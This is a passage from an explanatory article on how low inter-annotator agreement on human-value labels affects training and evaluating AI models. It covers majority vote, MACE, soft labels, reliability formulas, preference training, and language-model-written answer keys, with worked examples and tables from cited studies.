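The evidence doesn't yet favour either view overall. Epstein and colleagues argue for perspectivism partly because people disagreed even after training and screening, but the screening covered only two values, and unclear guidelines may explain much of the disagreement about humility. But a poor instrument alone can't easily explain why people's own values predicted which values they saw in the texts. The most informative test would be to have the same person label a text twice, which neither Epstein and colleagues nor Dobrinoiu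 and colleagues report doing. People have few stable perspectives to preserve if they contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other. If they repeat their own labels weeks later and still differ from one another after discussing the definitions, better guidelines could make them agree only by overruling some of them.

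## What does low agreement imply for training AI systems on value labels?

Developers usually combine several annotators' answers about a text into one training target, the output that a model learns to reproduce. Kappa measures agreement among the answers before they are combined. Whether answers with a low kappa produce a useful target therefore depends on how the developer combines them and why the annotators disagreed.

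### Majority vote and MACE

The simplest way to combine annotators' answers into one training label is majority vote. With three annotators and a yes/no question for each value, a text gets the label "humility" if at least two of them marked it. This works well if every question has a true answer, annotators usually find it, and they make their mistakes independently. Under those conditions, if each annotator is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time.

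Majority vote works badly if readers really differ. Suppose one reader in ten sees humility in a certain kind of post. At least two of three randomly chosen annotators will mark it in only 2.8% of such posts, so a model trained on the majority labels learns that humility is rarer than readers find it. With nine annotators per post, a majority will mark it in less than 0.1% of posts. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same bias more generally, with voted labels overstating the probability of the majority's answer when annotators genuinely disagree.

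Voting on each value separately can also produce a set of values that nobody chose. Suppose three readers of the lockdown argument each mark two of its three values, and each leaves out a different one. The majority label then contains all three. If each reader instead marks a single, different value, the majority label is empty, and the argument enters training as a text that expresses no value, although every reader saw one.

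MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) gives some annotators more weight than others. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it for crowdsourcing, where some workers answer carelessly to earn money faster. The model assumes that each question has one true answer. An annotator either gives that answer or "spams", meaning they answer from a personal habit unrelated to the text, such as always saying no. An annotator's competence is the probability that they don't spam.

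MACE estimates both the annotators' competences and the true answers, since neither is known at the start. It uses an algorithm called expectation maximisation (*What is the ground truth?*, 2021), which estimates the competences from provisional answers, uses those competences to improve the answers, and repeats both steps. *Crowdsourcing strong labels for sound event detection* (2021) applies MACE to data with several labels per item by treating each item-label pair as a separate yes/no question.

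Suppose annotator A has a competence of 0.9, B and C each have 0.3, and all three toss a coin when they spam. A marks humility on a post, and B and C don't. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the probability that humility is the true answer is about 0.85, so A's label is chosen over the majority's.

This is useful when B and C are careless, and Hovy and colleagues report considerable improvements over standard baselines. But the model estimates competence from the pattern of agreement, so a careful annotator with an unusual reading can get the same low score as a careless one. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) examines how spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels. It describes the assumption that non-spammers give the correct answer as "an intentional simplification". Kiesel and colleagues used MACE to merge their workers' answers. If one competence score covered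 all 54 values, a worker with an unusual view of humility would lose little weight, but a separate score for humility could leave that worker's answers on it with almost no weight.

### How many annotators make a reliable average?

Averaging over more annotators makes a label more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much longer tests improve reliability, gives the size of the gain. If one annotator's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* annotators has a reliability of

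*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula follows from treating each rating as the sum of a part that all annotators share and a part specific to one annotator. If the total variance is 1, the shared part has variance *r* and the individual part has variance 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* ratings leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by *k*, if the individual parts are independent. The shared part then makes up *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) of the variance of the average, which simplifies to the formula.

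For yes/no labels, Fleiss' kappa approximates *r* well. The first row of the table uses the kappa for Dobrinoiu and colleagues' five students, and the last row uses the mean alpha for Kiesel and colleagues' workers.

| Reliability of one annotator | Average of 3 | Average of 6 | Average of 16 | Annotators needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 282 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 16 |
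| 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 5 |

A project with a kappa of 0.20 could therefore reach Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80 without changing its guidelines, if it could afford 16 annotators per text.

Real gains may be smaller than the formula predicts. The average correlation between two of Epstein and colleagues' raters was 0.201. Under the formula's assumptions, one person's ranking should then correlate at about 0.33 with the average of five others, but the actual figure was 0.260. Rounded averages and tied rankings may explain part of the gap.

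Even a reliable average may match the opinion of few or none of the annotators. If 40% of readers rate the humility in a post at 6 out of 6 and the rest rate it at 0, large groups will reliably produce an average of about 2.4. A model trained on that average learns that the post expresses humility weakly, though no reader thought so. It would learn the same from a post that everyone rated 2 or 3.

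### Soft labels

A soft label stores the share of annotators who chose a value. If two of three annotators mark humility, the target is 0.67. Models commonly learn from such targets by minimising the cross-entropy loss

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

where *q* is the target and *p* is the model's predicted probability. The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the model does best by predicting the share of annotators who would say yes. With a majority label, *q* is 0 or 1, and the same loss rewards certainty. Developers can also train on each annotator's answer as a separate example. If every text has the same number of annotators, this is equivalent to using soft labels, because the average of the separate losses equals the loss for the average answer.

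Three annotators give only a rough estimate of the share of readers who see a value in a post. If a third of readers see humility in a kind of post, about 30% of such posts will get a soft label of zero by chance. Over many similar posts these errors cancel out, and the average soft label approaches one third. Averaging doesn't remove the bias of majority vote.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on soft labels with training on majority labels by how far a model's predictions are from the distribution of annotators' answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.356 with soft labels and 0.575 with majority labels. Soft labels did better, but this is a modest test because they are meant to improve this measure.

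Part of an apparent gain from soft labels can also come from collecting new labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects for image classifiers. In one case, accuracy rose by 20 points, of which 14 came from replacing the old labels with a new majority label and 6 came from making the labels soft. These results do not concern human values.

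*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators disagree systematically, the distribution of their answers is the correct target and a single vote approximates it poorly. This is persuasive if the aim is to predict how a population reads a text. But as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out, such distributions, called soft labels, also aggregate opinions. They record how many annotators held a minority view but not who those annotators were.

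An invented example shows the harm this can do. Suppose 30% of posts express thanks, 30% express awe at nature, and 40% express neither. Half of the annotators mark humility on all the thanks posts and only those, and the other half mark it on all the nature posts and only those. With a large pool of annotators, the soft label is 0.5 for thanks and nature posts and 0 for the rest. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree on 30% of posts on average, compared with the 42% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.29.

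Suppose instead that every annotator tosses a coin to label each post about thanks or nature. The soft labels and kappa are the same as in the first case, where a model given each annotator's half can predict every label. With coin tosses, no model can do better than chance on those posts, which are 60% of the total. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only if they know which answers came from the same person.

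### Models of annotators and groups

Developers can train a model on each annotator's labels by giving it a separate output for each annotator, while all outputs share the same processing of the text. This requires many labels per person, and the developer still doesn't know what to predict for a new user. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) therefore groups annotators who tend to agree with each other and models each group. Across several subjective labelling tasks, two versions of this approach outperformed both majority labels and models of individual annotators. Pooling similar people gives each model more data but loses some individual detail.

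Datasets with few annotators per text provide little evidence about groups of annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in the HateXplain dataset. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes models overconfident on posts that annotators disagree about. But with only three annotators per post, the researchers couldn't tell whether annotators disagreed because they had different thresholds for hatefulness or because some had misread the post.

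A good model of individuals should also predict their answers better than the majority opinion does, which can be hard. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used World Values Survey responses from over 93,000 people. They gave language models some of a person's answers and asked them to predict others. The survey covers people's own values rather than the values they see in texts.

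| Method of prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 73.7% |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did slightly worse with 200 of a person's answers than a method that ignored the person. The answers were informative, since using them to find similar respondents raised accuracy by almost nine points over always predicting the worldwide majority answer. GPT-4o made poor use of them, so a weak result from one personalised model doesn't show that people's differences are random.

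### Grouping judgments by Schwartz's values

*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups judgments instead of people, because the same person may judge one case out of concern for security and another case out of concern for equality. Its main source is ValuePrism, the GPT-4-generated dataset from Value Kaleidoscope. ValuePrism marks each value, right or duty as supporting or opposing an action. GPT-4o-mini assigned these judgments to Schwartz's ten values, and ten psychologists approved 95% of a sample of 3,000 assignments.

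The model represents each text as a list of numbers, learns another list for each value, and adds the two before predicting the judgment. If a judgment involves several values, the model averages their lists first. Training adds a penalty when, for any value, the average predicted chance of a judgment such as "support" differs from that judgment's actual share. The penalty is meant to calibrate the model for every value, so that when it gives security-based judgments a 70% chance of being "support", about 70% of them are.

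The table compares this method with a model trained only on majority judgments and with the better of two other methods that use groups. For the first two datasets, the score is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the third, it is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the reply people preferred. Guessing gives 0.50 on both measures.

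| Judgments | Groups | Majority only | Best rival using groups | Value calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or opposition in everyday situations, by GPT-4 | Schwartz's 10 values | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Safety of 990 chatbot conversations, by people | Age, gender and other attributes | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Preferences between chatbot replies, by people | 7 values | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

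The largest gain, 0.17, is on the judgments that GPT-4 wrote. It mainly shows that the value behind a judgment is informative, because the method receives that value at test time and the majority model does not. For example, opposition to a judgment about lying is easier to predict when the model is told that the judgment rests on honesty. The comparison with other methods that also use groups is fairer. The preference data are closest to what chatbots are trained on, and there the gain over majority labels was only three points.

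A test with random groups gives better evidence that the groups mean something. On the safety ratings, a model with random groups scored 0.68, against 0.74 for one with the real groups and no calibration penalty. Parappan and Henao also report that grouping by Schwartz's values removes 98% of the disagreement about duties. This is much weaker evidence, because ValuePrism averages only 2.3 duties per situation, and two opposing judgments stop counting as a disagreement when they fall into different groups, whatever the groups are.

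### Soft labels from repeated runs of a language model

Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, trained a classifier for Schwartz's ten values on posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. GPT-4 labelled 20,000 posts five times each. The training target for a value was 1.0 if GPT-4 found it in four or five runs, 0.6 if it found it in three, and 0 if it found it in two or fewer. They also tried using the plain average of the five labels as the target, but this pushed the classifier's predictions towards the middle and blurred the difference between clear and weak expressions of a value.

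These targets reflect how consistently GPT-4 labels a post, not how much people disagree about it. In a first check on 200 posts per value, mean kappa was 0.649 among GPT-4's five runs and 0.301 among three human experts. If GPT-4 misreads a kind of post the same way every time, those posts still get confident targets.

The researchers treated the experts' labels as a benchmark with its own uncertainty. In a second check, three other experts could mark several values on each of 1,000 posts. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.71 against new GPT-4 labels but 0.53 against the experts' majority, where GPT-4 scored the same. The classifier had learned to reproduce GPT-4's labels, including a bias. Among posts that most experts placed under conservation, GPT-4 assigned 9.9% to openness to change instead, and the classifier assigned 16%. For example, experts linked posts about wanting to be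 healthy to conservation, while GPT-4 seemed to read them as about self-improvement.

The classifier captured some of the experts' uncertainty. Its predicted probabilities correlated at 0.45 with the share of experts who saw a value, ranging from 0.33 for power to 0.75 for benevolence. But the study compares seven models trained on the same soft labels, so it doesn't show how they would have done with yes/no labels.

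### Aggregation in preference training

Chatbot developers often train a reward model, which scores replies, on people's choices between pairs of replies. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. In the usual formula, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the difference that best fits their choices is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model can therefore represent a split opinion. But a chatbot that only maximises the score will always give reply A, so the other 40% never get the reply they prefer.

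*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that collecting diverse preferences is not enough if a method still reduces the acceptable alternatives to a single target. Replacing individual choices with a majority vote loses more information, because a narrow majority then looks the same as a unanimous one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on aggregated preferences get equal reward for decisive choices whether people agree or not. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes two alternatives: training separate reward models for groups with different preferences, or adapting the reward to each person.

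Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement between raters affect the trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies for toxicity and four other qualities. They fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, using all ratings, the majority rating, the average rating, the first person's rating, or only replies on which everyone agreed. Using all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating.

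The difference may come partly from the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies, so majority vote left at most a third as many training examples. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so requiring full agreement must have removed most of the data. A fairer test would train on the same number of examples under each method. Lower toxicity also isn't evidence that a model better represents its raters' differing views.

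There is also evidence that preferences reveal little about values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for preferring one reply to another. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A developer who replaces value labels with preferences because the labels have low kappa may get a training target that contains little information about values.

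### Agreement at the cost of usable detail

The VKontakte experts agreed somewhat more on broad categories. Their mean label-wise kappa, calculated from the published figures, was 0.49 for Schwartz's ten values and 0.56 for his four higher-order groups. The overall kappa hardly changed, from 0.60 to 0.61, while GPT-4's F1 against the experts rose from 0.53 to 0.64. The broad groups may suit a sociologist tracking general trends, but a system that has to make decisions may need the distinctions between the ten values.

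Sorensen and colleagues give the example of lying to protect a friend's feelings, where honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favor of it. Schwartz's category of benevolence includes both values. If one annotator marks honesty and another marks the friend's well-being, they disagree on both specific values but agree on benevolence. The broad label is more reliable, but an assistant trained on it would not learn whether to recommend the lie.

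The alternative is a target that keeps several values with their weights. Value Kaleidoscope scores an action by adding up, over all values it finds, the relevance of each value times its support:

score = Σ relevance × support

Support is positive if the value favours the action and negative if it opposes it. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a support of −1, and the friend's well-being has 0.8 and +1. The total is −0.1, close to the score of an action that involves no values. Keeping the terms separate shows the conflict and lets a user reduce the weight of either value. Sorensen and colleagues found that when their system's verdict was uncertain, other researchers were more likely to have classed the case as ambiguous or controversial.

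Value weights from one topic may not suit another. Yao and colleagues asked over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank the values behind their answers to concrete questions. Conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 versus 0.153), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 versus 0.361). A single ranking for each person or country would not show this reversal.

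### When does a low kappa rule out a target?

Labels with a low kappa are unusable as an alignment target when the noise is random and the labels are few. At the kappa reported for Dobrinoiu and colleagues' 50 opinions, the average of all five students' labels would have a reliability of only 0.07. Neither soft labels nor MACE could recover much from so little data, unless that kappa is an artefact of how the researchers calculated it.

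More training texts can make random labelling errors tolerable. Suppose 1% of texts express humility and annotators answer wrongly 2% of the time, whatever the text. Kappa is only 0.32, and most "yes" labels are wrong. But annotators say yes to 98% of the texts that express humility and to 2% of the others. A model can learn this difference if it has enough examples and the texts have recognisable features. If the errors followed a pattern, for instance if annotators regularly mistook politeness for humility, the model would learn the mistake too.

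The inference also fails when disagreement is stable and the developer models it, as in the invented case where some readers find humility in thanks and others find it in awe. Stable differences are only one of several sources of disagreement, so the developer needs evidence for them. To provide it, a model of annotators or groups should predict new labels better than the majority answer, and better than the same model with annotators grouped at random. The developer also needs a way to learn which reading suits a new user, such as a few calibration questions.

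When one system has to give everyone the same answer, its developers still have to choose which reading it acts on, even if they can model every reader accurately. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* compares this to the way a court rules by majority but records the dissenting opinions. Developers can also keep a record of dissent by storing each annotator's answers under an anonymous identifier. They can compute majority, MACE or soft labels from these answers at any time, but they can't recover the answers from a merged label.

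## What does low agreement imply for evaluating models with value labels?

Developers also use value labels as the answer key when they test a model. Random labelling errors in training data can cancel out over thousands of texts, but every error in test data raises or lowers the model's score. When annotators often disagree, the score can be low even for a perfect model, or high for one that has learned very little.

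### How noisy labels limit a score

Suppose again that 1% of texts express a value and that annotators answer wrongly 2% of the time. A researcher scores a model that makes no mistakes against one annotator's labels. The annotator marks 98% of the texts that express the value and 2% of the others, or 2.96% of all texts. The model marks only the 1% that express it. The annotator marked nearly all of those texts too, but two thirds of the annotator's marks are wrong, and each of these counts as a miss by the model. The model's F1 is therefore 2 × 0.98 / (1 + 2.96), or 0.49.

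A second annotator scored in the same way would get 0.34. A model with an F1 of 0.40 would look poor but still be better than a careful human at this task. If the researcher used the majority label of three annotators instead, the perfect model's score would rise to 0.94, because two annotators seldom mislabel the same text.

Noise also makes models harder to rank. If a share *e* of yes/no labels is wrong at random, a model that is right on a share *a* of the questions will match the labels on

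*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

With 20% of labels wrong, models that are right 90% and 95% of the time score 74% and 77%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, and a researcher needs nearly three times as many questions to detect it. Random label errors don't reverse the models' order on average, but errors that a model shares with the annotators can. If annotators regularly mistake politeness for humility, a model that makes the same mistake may score higher than one that doesn't.

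### When people agree with a model more than with each other

Epstein and colleagues compared several predictions with individual people's ratings of social media posts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts with high agreement, then built a personalised version that also used each person's 25 calibration answers. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

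| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation | Share of a 0.45 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.165 | 37% |
| Another person | 0.201 | 45% |
| Rounded average of the other raters | 0.260 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 | 66% |
| Personalised model | 0.334 | 75% |

People agreed with the fine-tuned model more than with another person, but the model didn't necessarily surpass human judgement. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each rating combines a signal that all readers share with independent noise. Under that assumption, if two people's ratings correlate at *r*, the shared signal correlates with one person's rating at √*r*. With *r* at 0.201, a perfect predictor of the signal would correlate with one person's rating at about 0.45.

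Another person scores only 0.201 because that person's ratings are noisy too. A model can score higher if its ratings are less noisy than one person's, even if it captures only moderately well what people's ratings have in common.

The ceiling of 0.45 is a rough estimate because the published figures are averages of rank correlations with many ties, which don't follow the formula exactly. The formula also treats all differences between readers as noise, although some of these differences seem to be stable. A personalised model can predict the stable differences, so its ceiling depends on how consistently people repeat their own ratings. If a person rated the same items twice and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.50, the ceiling would be √0.50, or about 0.71.

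The personalised model's score may also overstate how well it would work for new users, because Epstein and colleagues tested it on new posts but not on new people. Its final stage, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), used both the fine-tuned model's predictions and the person's calibration answers. Twenty-five answers on a seven-point scale are almost enough to identify a person, so the forest could have learned individual raters' habits from their training posts. The forest was also trained on 3,000 posts, five times as many as the fine-tuned model, so the extra data may explain some of the rise from 0.294 to 0.334. Training the same forest without the calibration answers would show how much of the rise came from personalisation.

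A second measure in the study is the average distance from the crowd's rating on the scale from 0 to 6. It was 0.763 for the fine-tuned model and 1.113 for an individual person, but this measure makes models look better than they are on rare values. For personal security, the model's distance was 0.395. People's average rating for that value was only 0.21 on posts that GPT-4o had not flagged for it, so a program that always answered zero would probably have been closer to the crowd than the model.

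### Broad categories need their own baselines

F1 needs a similar check, because a classifier that assigns a label to every text can score well if the label is common. If the label applies to a share *p* of texts, this classifier has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). That is 0.02 for a label that applies to 1% of texts and 0.75 for one that applies to 60%.

In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on their American arguments and tested it at every level of their taxonomy.

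| Level | BERT's F1 | F1 of always saying "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 54 values | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 20 categories | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 4 higher-order groups | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 2 halves, by focus | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 halves, by motive | 0.96 | 0.96 |

BERT's F1 nearly triples between the 54 values and the four groups, but it starts above the baseline and ends below it. BERT's advantage was statistically significant only for the 54 values. At the broadest level, its precision and recall match those of always saying "yes", so it had apparently learned to say "yes" almost every time.

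F1 somewhat understates BERT's performance on the four groups, where BERT was right on 67% of decisions and always answering "yes" was right on 60%. Accuracy, in contrast, overstates performance on rare labels. BERT's accuracy on the 54 values was 92%, but always answering "no" would have done equally well.

*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports newer results for broad categories. Yeste and Rosso trained classifiers based on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on an English machine translation of ValuesML. The table's baseline is calculated from the published label frequencies.

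| Category | Share of test sentences | Always "yes" | Best F1 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 25% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Self-protection | 35% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Social focus | 28% | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Personal focus | 27% | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Openness to change | 8% | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Conservation | 20% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Self-transcendence | 12% | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
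| Self-enhancement | 18% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

A classifier scores high on growth partly because many sentences express growth. Yeste and Rosso call growth and self-protection the easiest pair because it has the highest average F1, but it also has the smallest average margin over the baseline. Self-transcendence and self-enhancement have the largest margin.

The classifiers for news sentences beat the baseline of assigning every label, while BERT, tested on arguments, does not, even though BERT's F1 is higher. Averaged over Schwartz's four higher-order groups, the news-sentence classifiers have an F1 of 0.46, which is 0.21 above their baseline of 0.25. BERT has an F1 of 0.71, which is 0.04 below its baseline. The baseline is lower for news sentences because a single sentence carries far fewer labels than an argument.

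The higher F1 for broad labels does not show that classifiers recognise them better than specific values, because always answering "yes" also scores higher on broad labels. The best single model had an average F1 of 0.29 on the eleven specific values that make up growth, and 0.54 on the broad label. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.05 on the specific values and 0.40 on growth. The model covered about 25% of the distance from this baseline to a perfect score on the specific values, and 23% on the broad label.

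Researchers can also inflate a score by leaving out sentences without values. Yeste and Rosso tried a filter that kept only sentences it judged to contain a value. On those sentences, the average F1 for growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77. On the full test set, counting sentences that the filter wrongly removed, the average stayed at 0.58. About half of all sentences contain a value, so a perfect filter would have doubled the frequency of both labels and raised the average F1 of a baseline that always answers "yes" from 0.46 to about 0.74.

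The cut-off that turns a predicted probability into a "yes" also affects the ranking. When Yeste and Rosso tuned separate cut-offs for openness to change and conservation, the basic model's average F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.38, probably because the cut-offs fitted the validation data too closely. They trained each model only once, so they advise caution about differences of one or two points.

### Answer keys written by language models

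Some researchers have language models write the reference labels because human labels are expensive and inconsistent. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* tests 20 models on 1,000 Russian texts, using labels from two other models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini. Both labelled 43,165 texts and agreed on the main value in 14,516 of them, about a third. The researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring texts for each of Schwartz's ten values.

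Two people also labelled each text. At least one of them chose the reference label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. Individual human judgments matched the reference 78.1% of the time. If two people each match it independently at that rate, both will match on 61% of texts and at least one will on 95%. The 95.0% figure is therefore not additional evidence that the labels are right.

People agreed more with the reference label (kappa 0.756) than with each other (0.582). As with Epstein and colleagues' model, the reference may be more consistent than one person. The best model tested, Gemma-4-26B, chose the reference label for 85.9% of the texts, more often than people did. But because ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini produced the reference labels, this could mean either that Gemma is better than people at recognising values or that it labels texts as those two models do.

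Splitting the texts by human support helps tell these explanations apart. The last two accuracies in this table are calculated from the published results.

| People who chose the reference label | Texts | Average accuracy of the 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 611 | 0.71 |
| One | 339 | 0.66 |
| Neither | 50 | 0.53 |

On the 50 texts where neither person chose the reference label, the models chose it from the ten values about half the time. Some of those labels may be right, since two people will occasionally both overlook the main value. But on 13 of the 50 texts, the two people agreed on a different value, so the models seem to share some readings that people don't.

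Agreement among models doesn't establish that their labels are valid. Suppose two models each choose the right value out of ten 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine values, a label they agree on is right more than 99% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every label, but only 80% of the labels are right. Models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere in between, and finding out where requires comparing their labels with people's.

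The 20 models overstated the share of openness-to-change values by 4.9 percentage points. GPT-4 had a similar bias with the VKontakte posts. If two models with this bias wrote an answer key, the bias would not show up as disagreement between them.

When a model's first answer differed from the reference label, the reference was its second or third choice 67.7% of the time, compared with about 22% if it had guessed. Many of these "errors" may be texts that express both values. Because only one value is allowed per text, when the reference is universalism, a model that ranks it just below benevolence gets the same score as one that doesn't detect it at all. The human labels can't show whether a text expresses both values, because annotators could record only one.

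But texts with two equally good labels should produce confusion in both directions. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. This imbalance persisted on the 611 texts where both people confirmed the reference label, so forced choice alone probably doesn't explain it.

The ranking of the models also hardly changed on those 611 texts (the rank correlation with the full test was 0.994). This is good evidence that contested labels didn't determine which models scored higher. But all 1,000 texts were ones on which two models agreed, so the ranking might be different on the two thirds of texts that were excluded because the two models disagreed.

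### Can a language model replace an annotator?

A model's consistency is a poor reason to use it instead of people. In an early stage of their VKontakte project, Milkova and Rudnev had GPT-3.5 and crowd workers label whether posts expressed any value. Kappa was 0.95 among three runs of GPT-3.5 and 0.44 among crowd workers. But the majority labels from GPT-3.5 and from the crowd workers both had an F1 of 0.65 against the majority labels of three experts.

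Crowd workers and GPT-3.5 reached that score with different mistakes. Crowd workers tended to miss values in posts about politics, parental pride and enjoying life, while GPT-3.5 often found values in advertisements and stock inspirational phrases. Adding more crowd workers would cancel out some of their individual errors, but adding more runs of GPT-3.5 would help very little because each run repeated nearly the same answers.

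A better test compares the model with the person it would replace. Researchers leave out one expert at a time and measure how well that expert and the model each match the remaining experts. If the model matches them at least as well as the expert does, it can take that expert's place without lowering agreement with the others.

Milkova and Rudnev's later check of GPT-4 on 1,000 posts allows a rough version of this test. By the relation between kappa and F1, one expert's F1 against another would be κ + (1 − κ)*p*. The experts' kappa for Schwartz's ten values together was 0.60, so this F1 is at least 0.60. GPT-4's F1 was only 0.53, even though it was scored against the experts' majority label, which is normally easier to match than one person's answers.

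The table shows the same comparison for the four higher-order groups. The baseline and the expert's score are calculated from the published kappas and the number of posts that most experts placed in each group, assuming those numbers cover all 1,000 posts.

| Group | Always "yes" | GPT-4 | Another expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
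| Conservation | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

GPT-4 comes close to replacing an expert only for self-enhancement. Its highest score, for self-transcendence, is hardly better than the score from always answering "yes", because more than half of the posts belong to that group. Newer models may do better, but they would need the same comparison.

The test becomes easier to pass when the experts disagree. For conformity, their kappa was 0.27 and GPT-4's F1 was 0.37. If about 9% of the posts express conformity, as the classifier estimated for the wider collection, another expert's F1 would be about 0.33 and GPT-4 would pass. But passing would mean only that GPT-4 is no worse than an expert whose conformity labels other experts seldom confirm. A researcher should set a minimum level of human agreement before using the test to justify replacing experts with a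 model.

### Scoring models when annotators disagree

If readers really differ about a text, a model should be scored on how well it predicts the split. Suppose a third of readers see humility in a certain kind of post. Model A gives humility a probability of 1/3 on these posts, and model B gives it 0. The table shows the models' average squared error when nine annotators label each post. Lower is better.

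| Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.159 | 0.145 |
| Share of annotators who marked humility | 0.025 | 0.136 |

Model B scores better against majority labels, although it never predicts that anyone will see humility, while model A scores clearly better against the annotators' shares. Sampling only nine annotators adds the same amount, *p*(1 − *p*)/9, to both models' errors, so it doesn't favour either. Epstein and colleagues prefer to score models against each person's own label, which also keeps minority readings in the test.

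Researchers should report results separately for each value, because an average can hide large differences. Milkova and Rudnev's classifier had an F1 of 0.53 against the experts overall, but 0.78 for benevolence and 0.21 for power. For each value, researchers should also compare the model's score with that of another annotator and with the score from always answering "yes".

Models need separate scores on texts with high and low agreement. When annotators nearly all agree, a different answer from the model is probably a mistake. When they split evenly, a confident answer in either direction is a mistake, and the model's predicted probabilities are more informative than its yes/no answers. Dropping the contested texts would make the test less ambiguous but would leave out the cases where a model's predictions most need to reflect disagreement among readers.

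Three annotators are too few to sort texts reliably by agreement, because they often miss a minority reading and the text then looks uncontested. Using the same labels to sort the texts and to score the model would also make the high-agreement texts look less contested than they are. It is safer to have one group of annotators sort the texts and another provide the labels for scoring.

A test of a personalised model should also include people whose ratings the developer didn't use in training, and should report results separately for different groups of readers. Epstein and colleagues found that personalisation helped more for men than for women and more for Republicans than for others, but their average correlation of 0.334 doesn't show these differences.
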